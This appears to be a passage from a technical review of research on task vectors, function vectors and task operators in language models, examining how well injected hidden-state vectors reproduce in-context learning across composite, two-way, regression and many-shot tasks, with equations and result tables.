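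Renewing the vector at every token isn't always enough either. Kwon and colleagues extended the linear task vector to longer outputs in four ways, fitting its matrix on either the first output token or all of them, and applying it before either the first token or each one. None of the four matched the demonstrations, even when the method calculated a new vector from the current hidden state before each token. However, these vectors enter at the last layer, where no later attention head can use them to find information in the query.

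### Vectors that cover only the next subtask

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated where in the prompt a usable task vector forms. In prompts with the usual "Q:" and "A:" markers, they saved hidden states from the "Q", the "A", both colons and the line break, and injected each at the matching token of a query without demonstrations. In three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, only the state from the colon just before the answer reliably restored the task. On most of the 14 simple tasks, states from the other tokens had almost no effect.

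Yet a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks help the classifier, but it was still accurate on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. So the hidden state can contain information about which task the prompt demonstrates without being able to make the model perform it. Li and colleagues call the usable representation "just-in-time" because it appears only when the model is about to answer.

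Li and colleagues then tested how much of a longer answer the model could get right with one vector. The model continued correctly after the first word on some tasks that repeat a step, such as giving three antonyms, or that rearrange a whole list. On tasks that mix different steps, it usually got only the first word right. One such task turns "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes" by giving an antonym, a capital city and a French translation. To make sure that the demonstrations weren't the problem, they tracked each part of the answer only on queries that the model answered entirely correctly with eight demonstrations.

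When the model succeeds on a repeated task, the vector may not be responsible for all three answers. Once the model has answered "fall" with "rise", the text contains an example of an antonym, and the model may continue the pattern. In a mixed task, the first answer doesn't show the model which task to do next. This could partly explain the difference between repeated and mixed tasks.

To find out where the later subtasks are represented, Li and colleagues injected vectors at the commas between answers. With vectors from the colon in the demonstrations, the next word was correct at most 0.4% of the time. With vectors from the matching comma, it was correct 30% to 46% of the time in the Gemma models and 20% to 29% in three Qwen3 models, but later words were still almost always wrong. The comma vectors also did worse than vectors for the same subtasks on their own, which they take as a sign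 that the full representation is spread over the colon and the comma.

This suggests a cause of failure that choosing different heads may not fix. The model can attend to real demonstrations in the prompt again at each comma. Standard extraction takes a vector only from the last token of the prompt, before much of the information about later subtasks is usable. In the Qwen3 models, function vectors had the same limited scope, even though Li and colleagues chose the heads separately for each task. In the Gemma models, they couldn't get function vectors to work at all.

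The colon may still contain some information about what follows. In the 27B model, the antonym vector differs slightly depending on whether the task is a single antonym, three antonyms or a chain that begins with one. Li and colleagues note that vocabulary could explain part of this difference. Any such information is not enough to make the model carry out the later subtasks.

### Hidden steps behind a short answer

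Tasks with one-word answers can test composition without requiring a long output. Two of Li and colleagues' simple tasks involve counting, such as counting the colours in "snake, gold, indigo". The model has to classify each word and keep a count, but it writes only "two". In all three Gemma models, vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy on both tasks. The models themselves improved considerably with more examples.

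Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, and that a vector at one token may not convey or restart this process. Overwriting a hidden state could also erase a partial count that earlier layers had stored there, though function vectors, which erase nothing, performed poorly on these tasks too.

However, a task with several hidden steps isn't always hard to transfer. Gemma's vectors worked better for naming the position of the colour in "monkey, oryx, white", even though the model must again work out which word is a colour. Conversely, the hard tasks for the Qwen3 models included translating a word into French and choosing the first of five items.

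Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors and Hendel and colleagues' task vectors on negation tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. The models were given sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to extract the negating word, here "not", and another was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The vectors were tested on queries that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

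With a vector, accuracy for the negating word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, but accuracy for the scope was between 0% and 50%. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that extracting several words may be difficult to convey, or that the models may not grasp scope well from examples. The first reason can't fully explain the low accuracy, because vectors in GPT-J also had only a minimal effect on a version of the task that asks for just the last word of the scope ("often" in this sentence). In that version, the model must find the scope and then select its last word, much as in Todd and colleagues' list tasks.

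But the demonstrations also worked poorly on the scope task. Few-shot accuracy was 24.5% in GPT-J and 32.6% in Qwen3-4B, below the 56.9% of a simple baseline. The vectors therefore came from models that often failed at the task, and some of the correct answers used for testing may be lucky guesses. The comparison task, extracting the negating word, is also easy because the answer is always "not", "no" or "n't". The study shows that vectors do poorly on scope, but not that composition is the reason.

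In one arithmetic task, the second step depends on six attention heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5" show that the model should add two numbers and then add one more. With 16 examples, the model was right 86% of the time. When the researchers disabled the six heads, the model got none of these answers right but did ordinary addition perfectly. These heads don't overlap with the function-vector heads, so a standard function vector might leave out the second step. Injecting vectors from each group of heads would test this.

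Heads outside the standard group also convey something about composite tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose outputs decode to words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. They call these lexical task heads and report that their outputs represent tasks differently from function vectors. To make the model name the capital of the country where a national park is located, they activated the heads for "country" and "capital city" together, multiplying the heads' average outputs by a scaling factor. Across three such composite tasks, this recovered 12% to 50% of performance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 17 simpler tasks, the range was 10% to 90%, so these heads don't always convey enough even for a single step.

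## Tasks where the right shift depends on the query

A function vector that makes a model capitalise letters only has to select a function the model learned in training. In other tasks, the demonstrations have to supply the function itself. In "(2, 1) → 1, (0, 3) → −9, (4, 2) →", the rule is to double the first number and subtract three times the second. The model is unlikely to have stored that rule, so it has to get the coefficients 2 and −3 from the examples and multiply them by the numbers in the query.

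Selecting a known function seems to take relatively little information. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts demonstrating factual relations and corrupted versions of them, then copied part of the hidden state from the intact prompt into the corrupted one. Copying 68 to 73 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the others restored none. But the model already knew these facts, so the result doesn't show how much information a new mapping would require.

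In principle, a fixed vector can convey a new mapping too. A hidden state can easily hold the coefficients 2 and −3, but the later layers must be able to read them and apply them to the query. Small transformers trained only on linear regression can do this to some extent. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found that the vectors these models form remain noisy and introduced a training algorithm to encourage better ones, but ordinary language models receive no such training.

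### A vector as one condensed demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives a limit on task vectors from a simplified transformer, which has no perceptrons and no softmax in its attention. The researchers train it on prompts in which every answer is $y_i = W x_i$, with a new random matrix $W$ for each prompt. If each input shares a token with its answer, the best single layer estimates the matrix as

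$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

and answers a query $x$ with $W'x$. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a matrix of zeros. Each demonstration contributes its answer $y_i$, weighted by the dot product of its input with the query, so examples similar to the query count for more.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. A single term $y_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, because all its outputs are multiples of $y_i$. Ten demonstrations can produce a matrix of rank ten.

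When the prompt also has an arrow between each input and its answer, the trained model collects a blend of the demonstrations at the arrows. Up to constant factors, the blend is

$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the positions of the demonstrations and not on their content. If the researchers inject this vector next to a query without demonstrations, the remaining layers treat it as one demonstration with input $x_{\text{tv}}$ and answer $y_{\text{tv}}$. The estimated matrix is then $y_{\text{tv}} x_{\text{tv}}^\top$, which has rank one. In their experiments with the simplified model, the task vector performed about as well as a single real example.

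A task mixed with its own inverse shows what this loses. Let $(1, 0)$ stand for "a" and $(0, 1)$ for "A", and suppose the demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". With both in the prompt, the estimate is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

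which swaps the two letters correctly. Now blend the demonstrations with weights 1 and 0.5. The condensed demonstration has the input $(1, 0.5)$ and the answer $(0.5, 1)$, so the estimate becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output is $(0.5, 1)$ for "a" and $(0.25, 0.5)$ for "A". Both favour "A", which is right only for the query "a". Equal weights would give a tie for both queries.

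The researchers prove that a rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line through the origin, so $y = kx$ for some number $k$. Applying the matrix to $y$ then gives $k^2 x$, which must equal $x$, so $k$ is 1 or −1. They therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on two-way tasks unless the answer is a copy of the input or its exact opposite.

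### Two-way tasks in a real model

The researchers tested this prediction on Llama-7B, using prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". They call these bijection tasks. Each query has only one correct answer, but the model must notice which direction to go. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations and with a task vector:

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Demonstrations, two-way | Vector, two-way |
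|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Verb and gerund | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

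The letter task shows the clearest gap. The vector works well in either direction alone, but when the task mixes directions, its accuracy falls to 55%, while demonstrations still give 100%. With the vector, the model usually produces the right letter, but often in the wrong case. On other tasks, part of the drop occurs even without vectors. On the past-tense task, demonstrations reach 98% in one direction and 99% in the other, but only 52% when the prompt mixes them.

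The rank argument can't literally explain these results, because it also rules out one-way tasks that work. Capitalising 26 letters requires outputs in many different directions, but a rank-one matrix produces only multiples of one vector. The task vector still reaches 91%, so Llama-7B must be supplying the capitalisation itself. The idea of a single condensed demonstration explains the results better. One example, "a → A", can select capitalisation, but it can't also show that capitals should become small letters.

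Even the comparison to one demonstration is loose, because the vector is often much more informative than a real example. In Llama-13B, a task vector without demonstrations does about as well as one real example on knowledge tasks (68.8% against 69.5%), somewhat better on two-way tasks (50.7% against 44.8%), and far better on linguistic tasks such as verb forms (85.2% against 56.2%).

The failures might also come from the extraction method. The extraction prompt ends with a query too, and if that query is a capital letter, the saved hidden state may already encode an instruction to make the answer lowercase. Injecting that state would also give the right letter in the wrong case about half the time, but the cause would be the choice of extraction query rather than a limit on fixed vectors. Sorting the errors by the case of the extraction query would help separate the two explanations.

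### Why antonyms work

Antonyms seem to contradict the argument, since they also form a two-way task, with both "happy → sad" and "sad → happy". The researchers treat antonyms as an exception where $y = -x$. But the hidden states of "hot" and "cold" are unlikely to be exact negatives, because the words share much of their meaning, as both describe temperatures.

A simpler explanation is that the model already has one function for finding opposites, which works the same way in both directions, so the vector only needs to select it. Translating between English and French in both directions probably requires two functions and a check on the language of the query. If so, the difficulty depends on which functions the model has learned, and a model that had learned one for swapping the case of a letter could also do that task with a fixed vector, which the rank argument rules out.

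Todd and colleagues' antonym vector for GPT-J also fits this account, because the model's later layers find the opposite of each word.

### Injecting several vectors

In the simplified model, a second condensed demonstration can repair the first. Suppose another blend of "a → A" and "A → a" uses the weights 0.5 and 1. Adding its matrix to the earlier one gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.25 \\ 1.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

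The output for "a" now favours "A", and the output for "A" favours "a". Both answers are right, though the margins are small because the two blends are similar.

The researchers tried the same idea on Llama-13B. They kept a few real demonstrations in the prompt and overwrote the hidden state at every arrow, each with a task vector from a different prompt. The results on two-way tasks were:

| Real demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | One vector, at the last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
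|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add between one and two percentage points. That agrees with the prediction, but the standard deviations over five trials are about as large. Going from one real demonstration to four helps much more. The experiment doesn't show that several vectors could replace the demonstrations altogether.

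### Which assumptions carry over

Some parts of the simplified model match a real language model. Measurements of how strongly each attention link affects the prediction show that in layer 10, each answer token draws mainly on its own pair. In layer 12, the final arrow draws on all the answers, just before layer 13, where injection works best. Altering one demonstration at a time changed the vector more for later demonstrations than for earlier ones, as the theory predicts. These results support the claim that a task vector blends the examples.

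They don't show that the later layers use the blend the way the simplified model does. Two of the model's artificial features seem harmless. It initially keeps inputs and answers in separate halves of the hidden state, but the researchers extend the analysis to inputs and answers that share dimensions. It also needs an empty token at the end of the prompt, but they show that a second attention head can replace this token. It matters more that the model leaves out the perceptrons and everything a language model learns from text, as the result on capitalisation shows.

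Another difference weakens the limit even without any nonlinear layers. The part of the simplified model's state that holds the answer starts out empty, so the whole answer has to come from the estimated matrix. In a real transformer, the later layers can also carry the query's own representation forward and change only part of it. Swapping the two letters then requires just a rank-one correction:

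$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all lowercase letters differed from their capitals in the same direction, one such correction could flip the case of any letter without changing which letter it is. So the proof doesn't establish that one vector could never avoid the two-way failures observed in Llama-7B.

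The theory also suggests that a task vector may be a backup. In the simplified model, the blends at the arrows don't reduce the error while the demonstrations are in the prompt, because the later layers can use the original pairs. The blends become useful when training randomly removes tokens. Injecting only the vector would then give the model the backup without the pairs it normally relies on.

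### Regression

Linear regression is a purer test of supplying a new mapping, because the coefficients are random numbers that the model can't have memorised. Kwon and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 30 examples written out as text, each a list of six numbers and its answer. In the linear task, the answer is $y = w \cdot x$. In the ReLU task, it comes from a random neural network with 100 units that set negative values to zero. The table gives the mean squared errors. The last row gives the expected error from always answering zero, calculated from the way Kwon and colleagues draw the inputs and functions.

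| Method | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Linear task vector | 5.13 | 3.45 |
| Function vector | 5.23 | 3.63 |
| Task vector | 5.97 | 4.05 |
| Always answering zero | 6 | 3 |

For the linear task, the expected error of answering zero is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot x)^2\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathbb{E}[w_k^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_k^2] = 6$$

because the inputs and coefficients are independent and each has mean zero and variance one. In these terms, the task vector conveys almost nothing. The function vector achieves 38% of the demonstrations' improvement, and the linear task vector 43%. These percentages are rough, since the functions that Kwon and colleagues happened to draw may have been smaller or larger than average.

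The demonstrations themselves work poorly here. Thirty exact examples are more than enough to determine six coefficients, so ordinary least squares would have an error close to zero. On the ReLU task, even with demonstrations, the model's error is no lower than the expected error of always answering zero, so the ReLU column can't show whether a vector conveys the mapping.

The rank argument doesn't predict the failure on the linear task. The answer is a single number, so the correct matrix has one row and its rank is one. A single demonstration would suffice if its input pointed in the direction of $w$. But a blend with weights fixed by position doesn't produce that direction, because the random inputs largely cancel when added, as do their answers. The vector loses the information because it averages the examples instead of fitting them.

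Letting the vector depend on the query doesn't help much either. The linear task vector is far better than the function vector at classification but only slightly better here, even though Kwon and colleagues recalculate it for every token of the answer. This vector acts at the last layer, where a linear change to the hidden state may not be enough to multiply six numbers by six coefficients and write out the result.

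In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a 9.5-million-parameter transformer trained specifically for regression, which it does well from examples. The model had to learn linear functions, linear functions with few nonzero coefficients, and small neural networks. Shuffling labels doesn't work as a control in regression, so the researchers disrupted in-context learning with prompts longer than any the model had seen in training. Neither function vectors nor in-context vectors restored its performance on these prompts.

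Their solution keeps the averaged head outputs but gives each head a trained weight. With $\bar a_{\ell j}$ for the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the vector added at that layer is

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}$$

Saglam and colleagues adjust the weights $\omega_{\ell j}$ by gradient descent to reduce the error, without changing the model. They report that this works for both regression and text. The heads' average outputs may therefore contain information that an unweighted sum over a few heads loses.

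However, these long prompts still contain the demonstrations. The model fails because it never learned to use the later positions, so the weighted vectors may partly correct that problem instead of conveying the function. For the same reason, the fact that function vectors fail this test is only weak evidence about how they would perform on a query without demonstrations.

### Rescaling attention as well as adding to it

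A more direct way to make the shift depend on the query is to look at what demonstrations do inside an attention head. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from the fact that a head's attention weights always add up to one. Any attention that goes to the demonstrations is therefore attention that the query's own tokens lose. If $u'$ is the head's output when it can't attend to the demonstrations, its output with them is exactly

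$$u = \rho\, u' + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of attention left for tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head takes from the demonstrations. The shift they cause is

$$u - u' = b - (1 - \rho)\, u'$$

which contains $u'$ and so depends on the query. Suppose a head places 80% of its attention on the demonstrations. Its output is then $0.2\,u' + b$. Adding $b$ to the bare query gives $u' + b$ instead, in which the query's own contribution is five times too strong.

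Xiong and colleagues replace the injected vector with a task operator, which stores both $\rho$ and $b$ for every head. They average these values over 32 validation queries with the same eight demonstrations in the prompt. At test time, the operator multiplies each head's output on the bare query by $\rho$ and adds $b$. It acts in every layer and on every token of the query, and continues to act as the model writes its answer. These are some of the results:

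| Model and task | Bare query | Function vector | Task vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 1.6% | 64.1% | 53.1% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversing a sequence | 0.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removing duplicates | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 37.9% | 41.7% | 41.3% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
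| Qwen3-8B, translation | 0.0% | 36.7% | 49.2% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reversing a sequence | 0.0% | 21.1% | 9.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, removing duplicates | 0.0% | 57.0% | 9.4% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 58.8% | 63.6% | 73.7% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery ratio on the maths problems rises from 9% with the function vector to 90% with the task operator. The operator also recovers most of the gain on reversing sequences and removing duplicates, where both vectors nearly fail. But a fixed vector can still do fairly well on such tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the function vector recovers about three quarters of the gain on removing duplicates, compared with 86% for the operator.

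Besides rescaling, the operator has the advantage of acting on many more tokens. When Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed words of the prompt template in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversing sequences fell from 39.1% to 7.8%, while accuracy on translation stayed at 67.2%. So for reversal, much of the gain comes from changing how the model processes the input sequence and its own output.

They also tested the operator's two parts separately on the template tokens. With only the rescaling or only the additions, accuracy fell to zero on all the word and sequence tasks. They conclude that both parts are necessary. This is true of the operator, but it doesn't rule out conveying these tasks with additions alone, since an ordinary function vector reaches 94.5% on capitalisation in the same model. Adding a fixed amount to every head in every layer seems to disrupt the model in a way that adding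 one well-placed vector doesn't.

Running a query with the operator takes about as much compute as running a bare query, but it needs more memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the operator stores about 131,000 numbers per token position for the additions (32 layers of 4,096) and another 1,024 for the rescaling, compared with 4,096 in total for a function vector. The operator is also tied to a particular template and can become unstable when $\rho$ is close to zero, which happens with long sets of demonstrations.

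Although the operator's effect depends on the query, $\rho$ and $b$ are fixed averages, so a head can't use different demonstrations for different queries. Xiong and colleagues found that the values are fairly stable across queries, but none of their eight tasks runs in both directions. If a head attended to "B → b" for a capital letter and to "a → A" for a small one, averaging $b$ would blend the two directions again, and the operator might fail for the same reason as a task vector.

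## Gains from adding more demonstrations

Todd and colleagues compute each function vector by averaging over 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each. A thousand demonstrations contribute to the vector, but the attention heads process only ten in any one prompt. Adding demonstrations to each prompt can therefore have a different effect from averaging over more prompts, and only the first resembles writing a longer prompt.

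### Prompts with hundreds of examples

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, and early experiments typically used fewer than 100 demonstrations. Once models could handle longer prompts, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, and other researchers used many more. According to *Where and What Matters* (2025), such studies used over 1,000 demonstrations and found steady improvements across language tasks.

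Smaller open models improve less reliably. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA science questions falls from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Qwen2.5-7B still needs 256 to 512 examples to reach its best result on most tasks, far more than the ten in a typical function-vector experiment.

The benefit also depends on how the model was trained. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares an ordinary Qwen model with one trained further for many-shot prompts. The task is to classify rows of a data table, and a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, gets the same examples. These are the accuracies on one dataset, called sylvine:

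| Examples | Ordinary Qwen | With further training | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.7% | 55.7% | 59.9% |
| 32 | 60.1% | 74.0% | 82.6% |
| 128 | 66.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| 512 | 59.9% | 84.0% | 90.7% |

The random forest shows that the extra examples contain useful information, but the ordinary model hardly benefits from it. If a vector from that model also didn't improve with more examples, we couldn't infer anything about the limits of vectors. A fair test needs a model and a task for which adding examples to the prompt keeps improving performance.

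### More examples or more prompts

*From Compression to Expression* (2025) analyses the number of demonstrations with a bias–variance decomposition, which also helps to separate the two meanings of "more examples". Let $h_i(K)$ be the task vector from prompt $i$ with $K$ demonstrations, and $\mu(K)$ its mean over prompts. The paper treats $\mu(\infty)$, the mean for infinitely many demonstrations, as the ideal vector. For an average over $P$ independent prompts, the expected squared distance from that ideal is

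$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} h_i(K) - \mu(\infty) \Big\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu(K) - \mu(\infty) \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{P}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_i(K) - \mu(K) \rVert^2$$

Averaging over more prompts shrinks the second term, the variance, but leaves the first term, the bias, unchanged. For example, averaging over more ten-example prompts gives a better estimate of $\mu(10)$, not of $\mu(100)$. Longer prompts can reduce both terms. The paper finds that with more demonstrations, vectors for the same task vary less and those for different tasks move further apart. These results are about the vectors' geometry, though, and a vector closer to the ideal does not necessarily produce more correct answers.

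Averaging task vectors over several prompts can help a great deal when single vectors are noisy. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested this in a three-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The model did no better than chance with a vector from one prompt. It improved steadily as the number of prompts rose to 50, but remained slightly worse than with demonstrations.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, obtained a similar benefit in language models without any extra demonstrations. Their state vector contains the attention outputs at the last arrow in the first $L$ layers. In its basic form, it works the same way as Hendel and colleagues' task vector. But a ten-shot prompt contains an arrow in every demonstration, so Li and colleagues average the state vectors from the last seven arrows. A further version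 adds a momentum term, which extrapolates from the changes between successive arrows. These are the average accuracies over 12 tasks:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Bare query | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Function vector | 44.7% | 37.4% |
| Task vector | 69.4% | 41.4% |
| Averaged state vector | 76.0% | 47.8% |
| With momentum | 76.3% | 49.7% |
| Ten demonstrations | 83.1% | 73.1% |

Averaging the vectors across arrows raises the recovery ratio from 83% to 91% in Llama 2 7B and from 53% to 63% in GPT-J, even though the earlier arrows follow fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues also found that the vectors' performance varies more with the choice of dummy query than with the demonstrations, so much of the benefit may come from removing traces of that query.

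### A function vector as a weighted sum

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang and colleagues split function vectors into parts to see what each example in a prompt contributes. They tested six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and took each function vector from a single prompt of three, five or ten examples.

To isolate example $i$, Wang and colleagues masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query. Extracting a function vector under this mask gives a single-example vector $v_i$. They then approximated the vector from the whole prompt as

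$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between this sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$, the share of variation that the sum explains, was at least 0.875. For prompts with three and five examples, injecting the sum preserved most of the actual vector's accuracy.

Part of this result follows from how attention works. Let $u_i$ be one head's output when it can attend only to example $i$, and let $S_i$ be the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over that example's tokens, where $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$. Ignoring attention to the rest of the prompt, the head's output with all the examples is

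$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{S_i}{\sum_k S_k}\, u_i$$

The vector is an exact weighted average, with each example weighted by its share of attention. Adding an example therefore takes weight from the others instead of making the vector stronger. But the shares differ between heads and prompts, so it isn't obvious that one set of weights should work for all of them.

As a control, Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector from single-example vectors from other prompts. The fit was clearly worse, but the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. So much of a function vector is common to all examples of a task, which limits how much another example can add.

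The main tests use at most ten examples. A preliminary check with 20 covered only two tasks and two Gemma models. With attention between the examples intact, the cosine similarity was somewhat lower (0.85 to 0.92), and the sum achieved 82% to 112% of the actual vector's accuracy.

### Attention to the more informative examples

Some examples say more about the task than others. "let → let" is consistent with both forming the past tense and repeating the word, whereas "make → made" is consistent only with the past tense. Suppose that the first number in a vector stands for the past tense and the second for repetition. If "let → let" and "set → set" each give $(0.5, 0.5)$ and "make → made" gives $(1, 0)$, then equal weights produce

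$$\tfrac13 (0.5, 0.5) + \tfrac13 (0.5, 0.5) + \tfrac13 (1, 0) \approx (0.67, 0.33)$$

Giving more weight to the unambiguous example makes the task clearer:

$$0.2\,(0.5, 0.5) + 0.2\,(0.5, 0.5) + 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0.8, 0.2)$$

These vectors are invented, but Wang and colleagues measured a similar shift in attention. They compared the normal model with one whose attention mask stopped the examples and the query from attending to one another but let the last token attend to all of them. In past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of the examples were unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to the examples with this mask, and 61% when each example could use information from earlier ones.

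Removing the mask changed the fitted weights in the same way. With five examples, of which only the second and fourth were unambiguous, the weights were 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.35 with the mask, and 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01 without it. The fifth example, which was ambiguous, had the largest weight with the mask and almost none without it, so adding another ambiguous example may hardly change the vector.

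Even under the mask, the heads tended to attend more to unambiguous examples. This difference disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous ones, so the keys must mark some examples as more informative. On tasks without deliberately ambiguous examples, the masked model attended most to the last examples in the prompt. Removing the mask spread attention more evenly, especially in ten-example prompts.

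### Routing or content

When examples can use information from earlier ones, both the attention weights and the values that the heads collect can change. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects with four versions of the function vector. They took the queries and keys from either the masked or the normal model, and did the same independently for the values. Let $F(a, b)$ be the injection accuracy, where $a$ refers to the queries and keys, $b$ refers to the values, and 0 and 1 stand for the masked and normal model. The contribution of query-key routing is its average effect under the two choices of values:

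$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12 \big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12 \big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The contribution of the values, $\phi_V$, has the same form with the roles reversed. Suppose accuracy is 40% with both parts masked, 60% with only routing normal, 45% with only the values normal, and 70% with both normal. Routing then contributes 22.5 of the 30 percentage points gained, and the values contribute 7.5.

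On tasks with ambiguous examples, routing contributed at least five points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task, number of examples and position. The values contributed that much in 56 combinations, and routing did too in all but three of those. On ordinary tasks, neither routing nor the values contributed as much as five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Letting examples interact therefore helps mainly by improving selection among them, which matters most when some are ambiguous.

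Which examples these heads attend to depends mostly on the demonstrations. On most of the ambiguous tasks, computing the last token's query vector from unrelated demonstrations shifted attention towards ambiguous examples. Changing the query word mainly reduced the total attention to the examples. Capitalisation was the main exception. These heads generally seem to attend more to examples that clarify the task than to examples that resemble the query.

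### What a longer sum can gain

More examples can reduce noise. Suppose each single-example vector is a shared task vector plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the weights add up to one, the noise in the weighted sum has variance

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2$$

which is $\sigma^2/n$ for equal weights. Ten examples reduce the typical size of the noise to 32% of its original value, and 100 examples reduce it to 10%. Further examples make little difference once the noise is too small to change the model's answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that redundancy between examples may also explain why the gains from longer prompts level off, although they didn't test this.

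A longer prompt is also more likely to contain an example that rules out a rival task. If only one in 20 examples is unambiguous, a ten-example prompt has none about 60% of the time, but a hundred-example prompt has none only 0.6% of the time. When a prompt does contain an unambiguous example, the attention heads can give it extra weight. Averaging vectors from many short prompts can't fully replace a long prompt, because most of the short prompts contain no such example.

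Some tasks have no shared rule to extract. If the demonstrations pair names with arbitrary telephone extensions, the model has to retrieve the one pair that matches the query. In principle, a vector with 4,096 numbers could hold 100 pairs in almost perpendicular directions, which later layers could separate. But the single-example vectors are too similar to look like separate records, and fixed weights can't favour the pair that matches a particular query.

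### Vectors built from hundreds of examples

Li and colleagues divided up to 100 examples into groups, then combined the groups' vectors into one state vector. Their simpler method averages the vectors. The other, called divide-and-conquer, builds a new prompt from one example per group, injects each group's vector at the arrow of its example, and extracts the final vector from that prompt.

Averaging and divide-and-conquer both started below the accuracy of prompting with demonstrations and improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. Divide-and-conquer began lower than averaging but overtook it. Li and colleagues consider 100 examples too long for an ordinary prompt, so their baseline prompt probably contains fewer. If so, the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit of a 100-example prompt the vector recovers.

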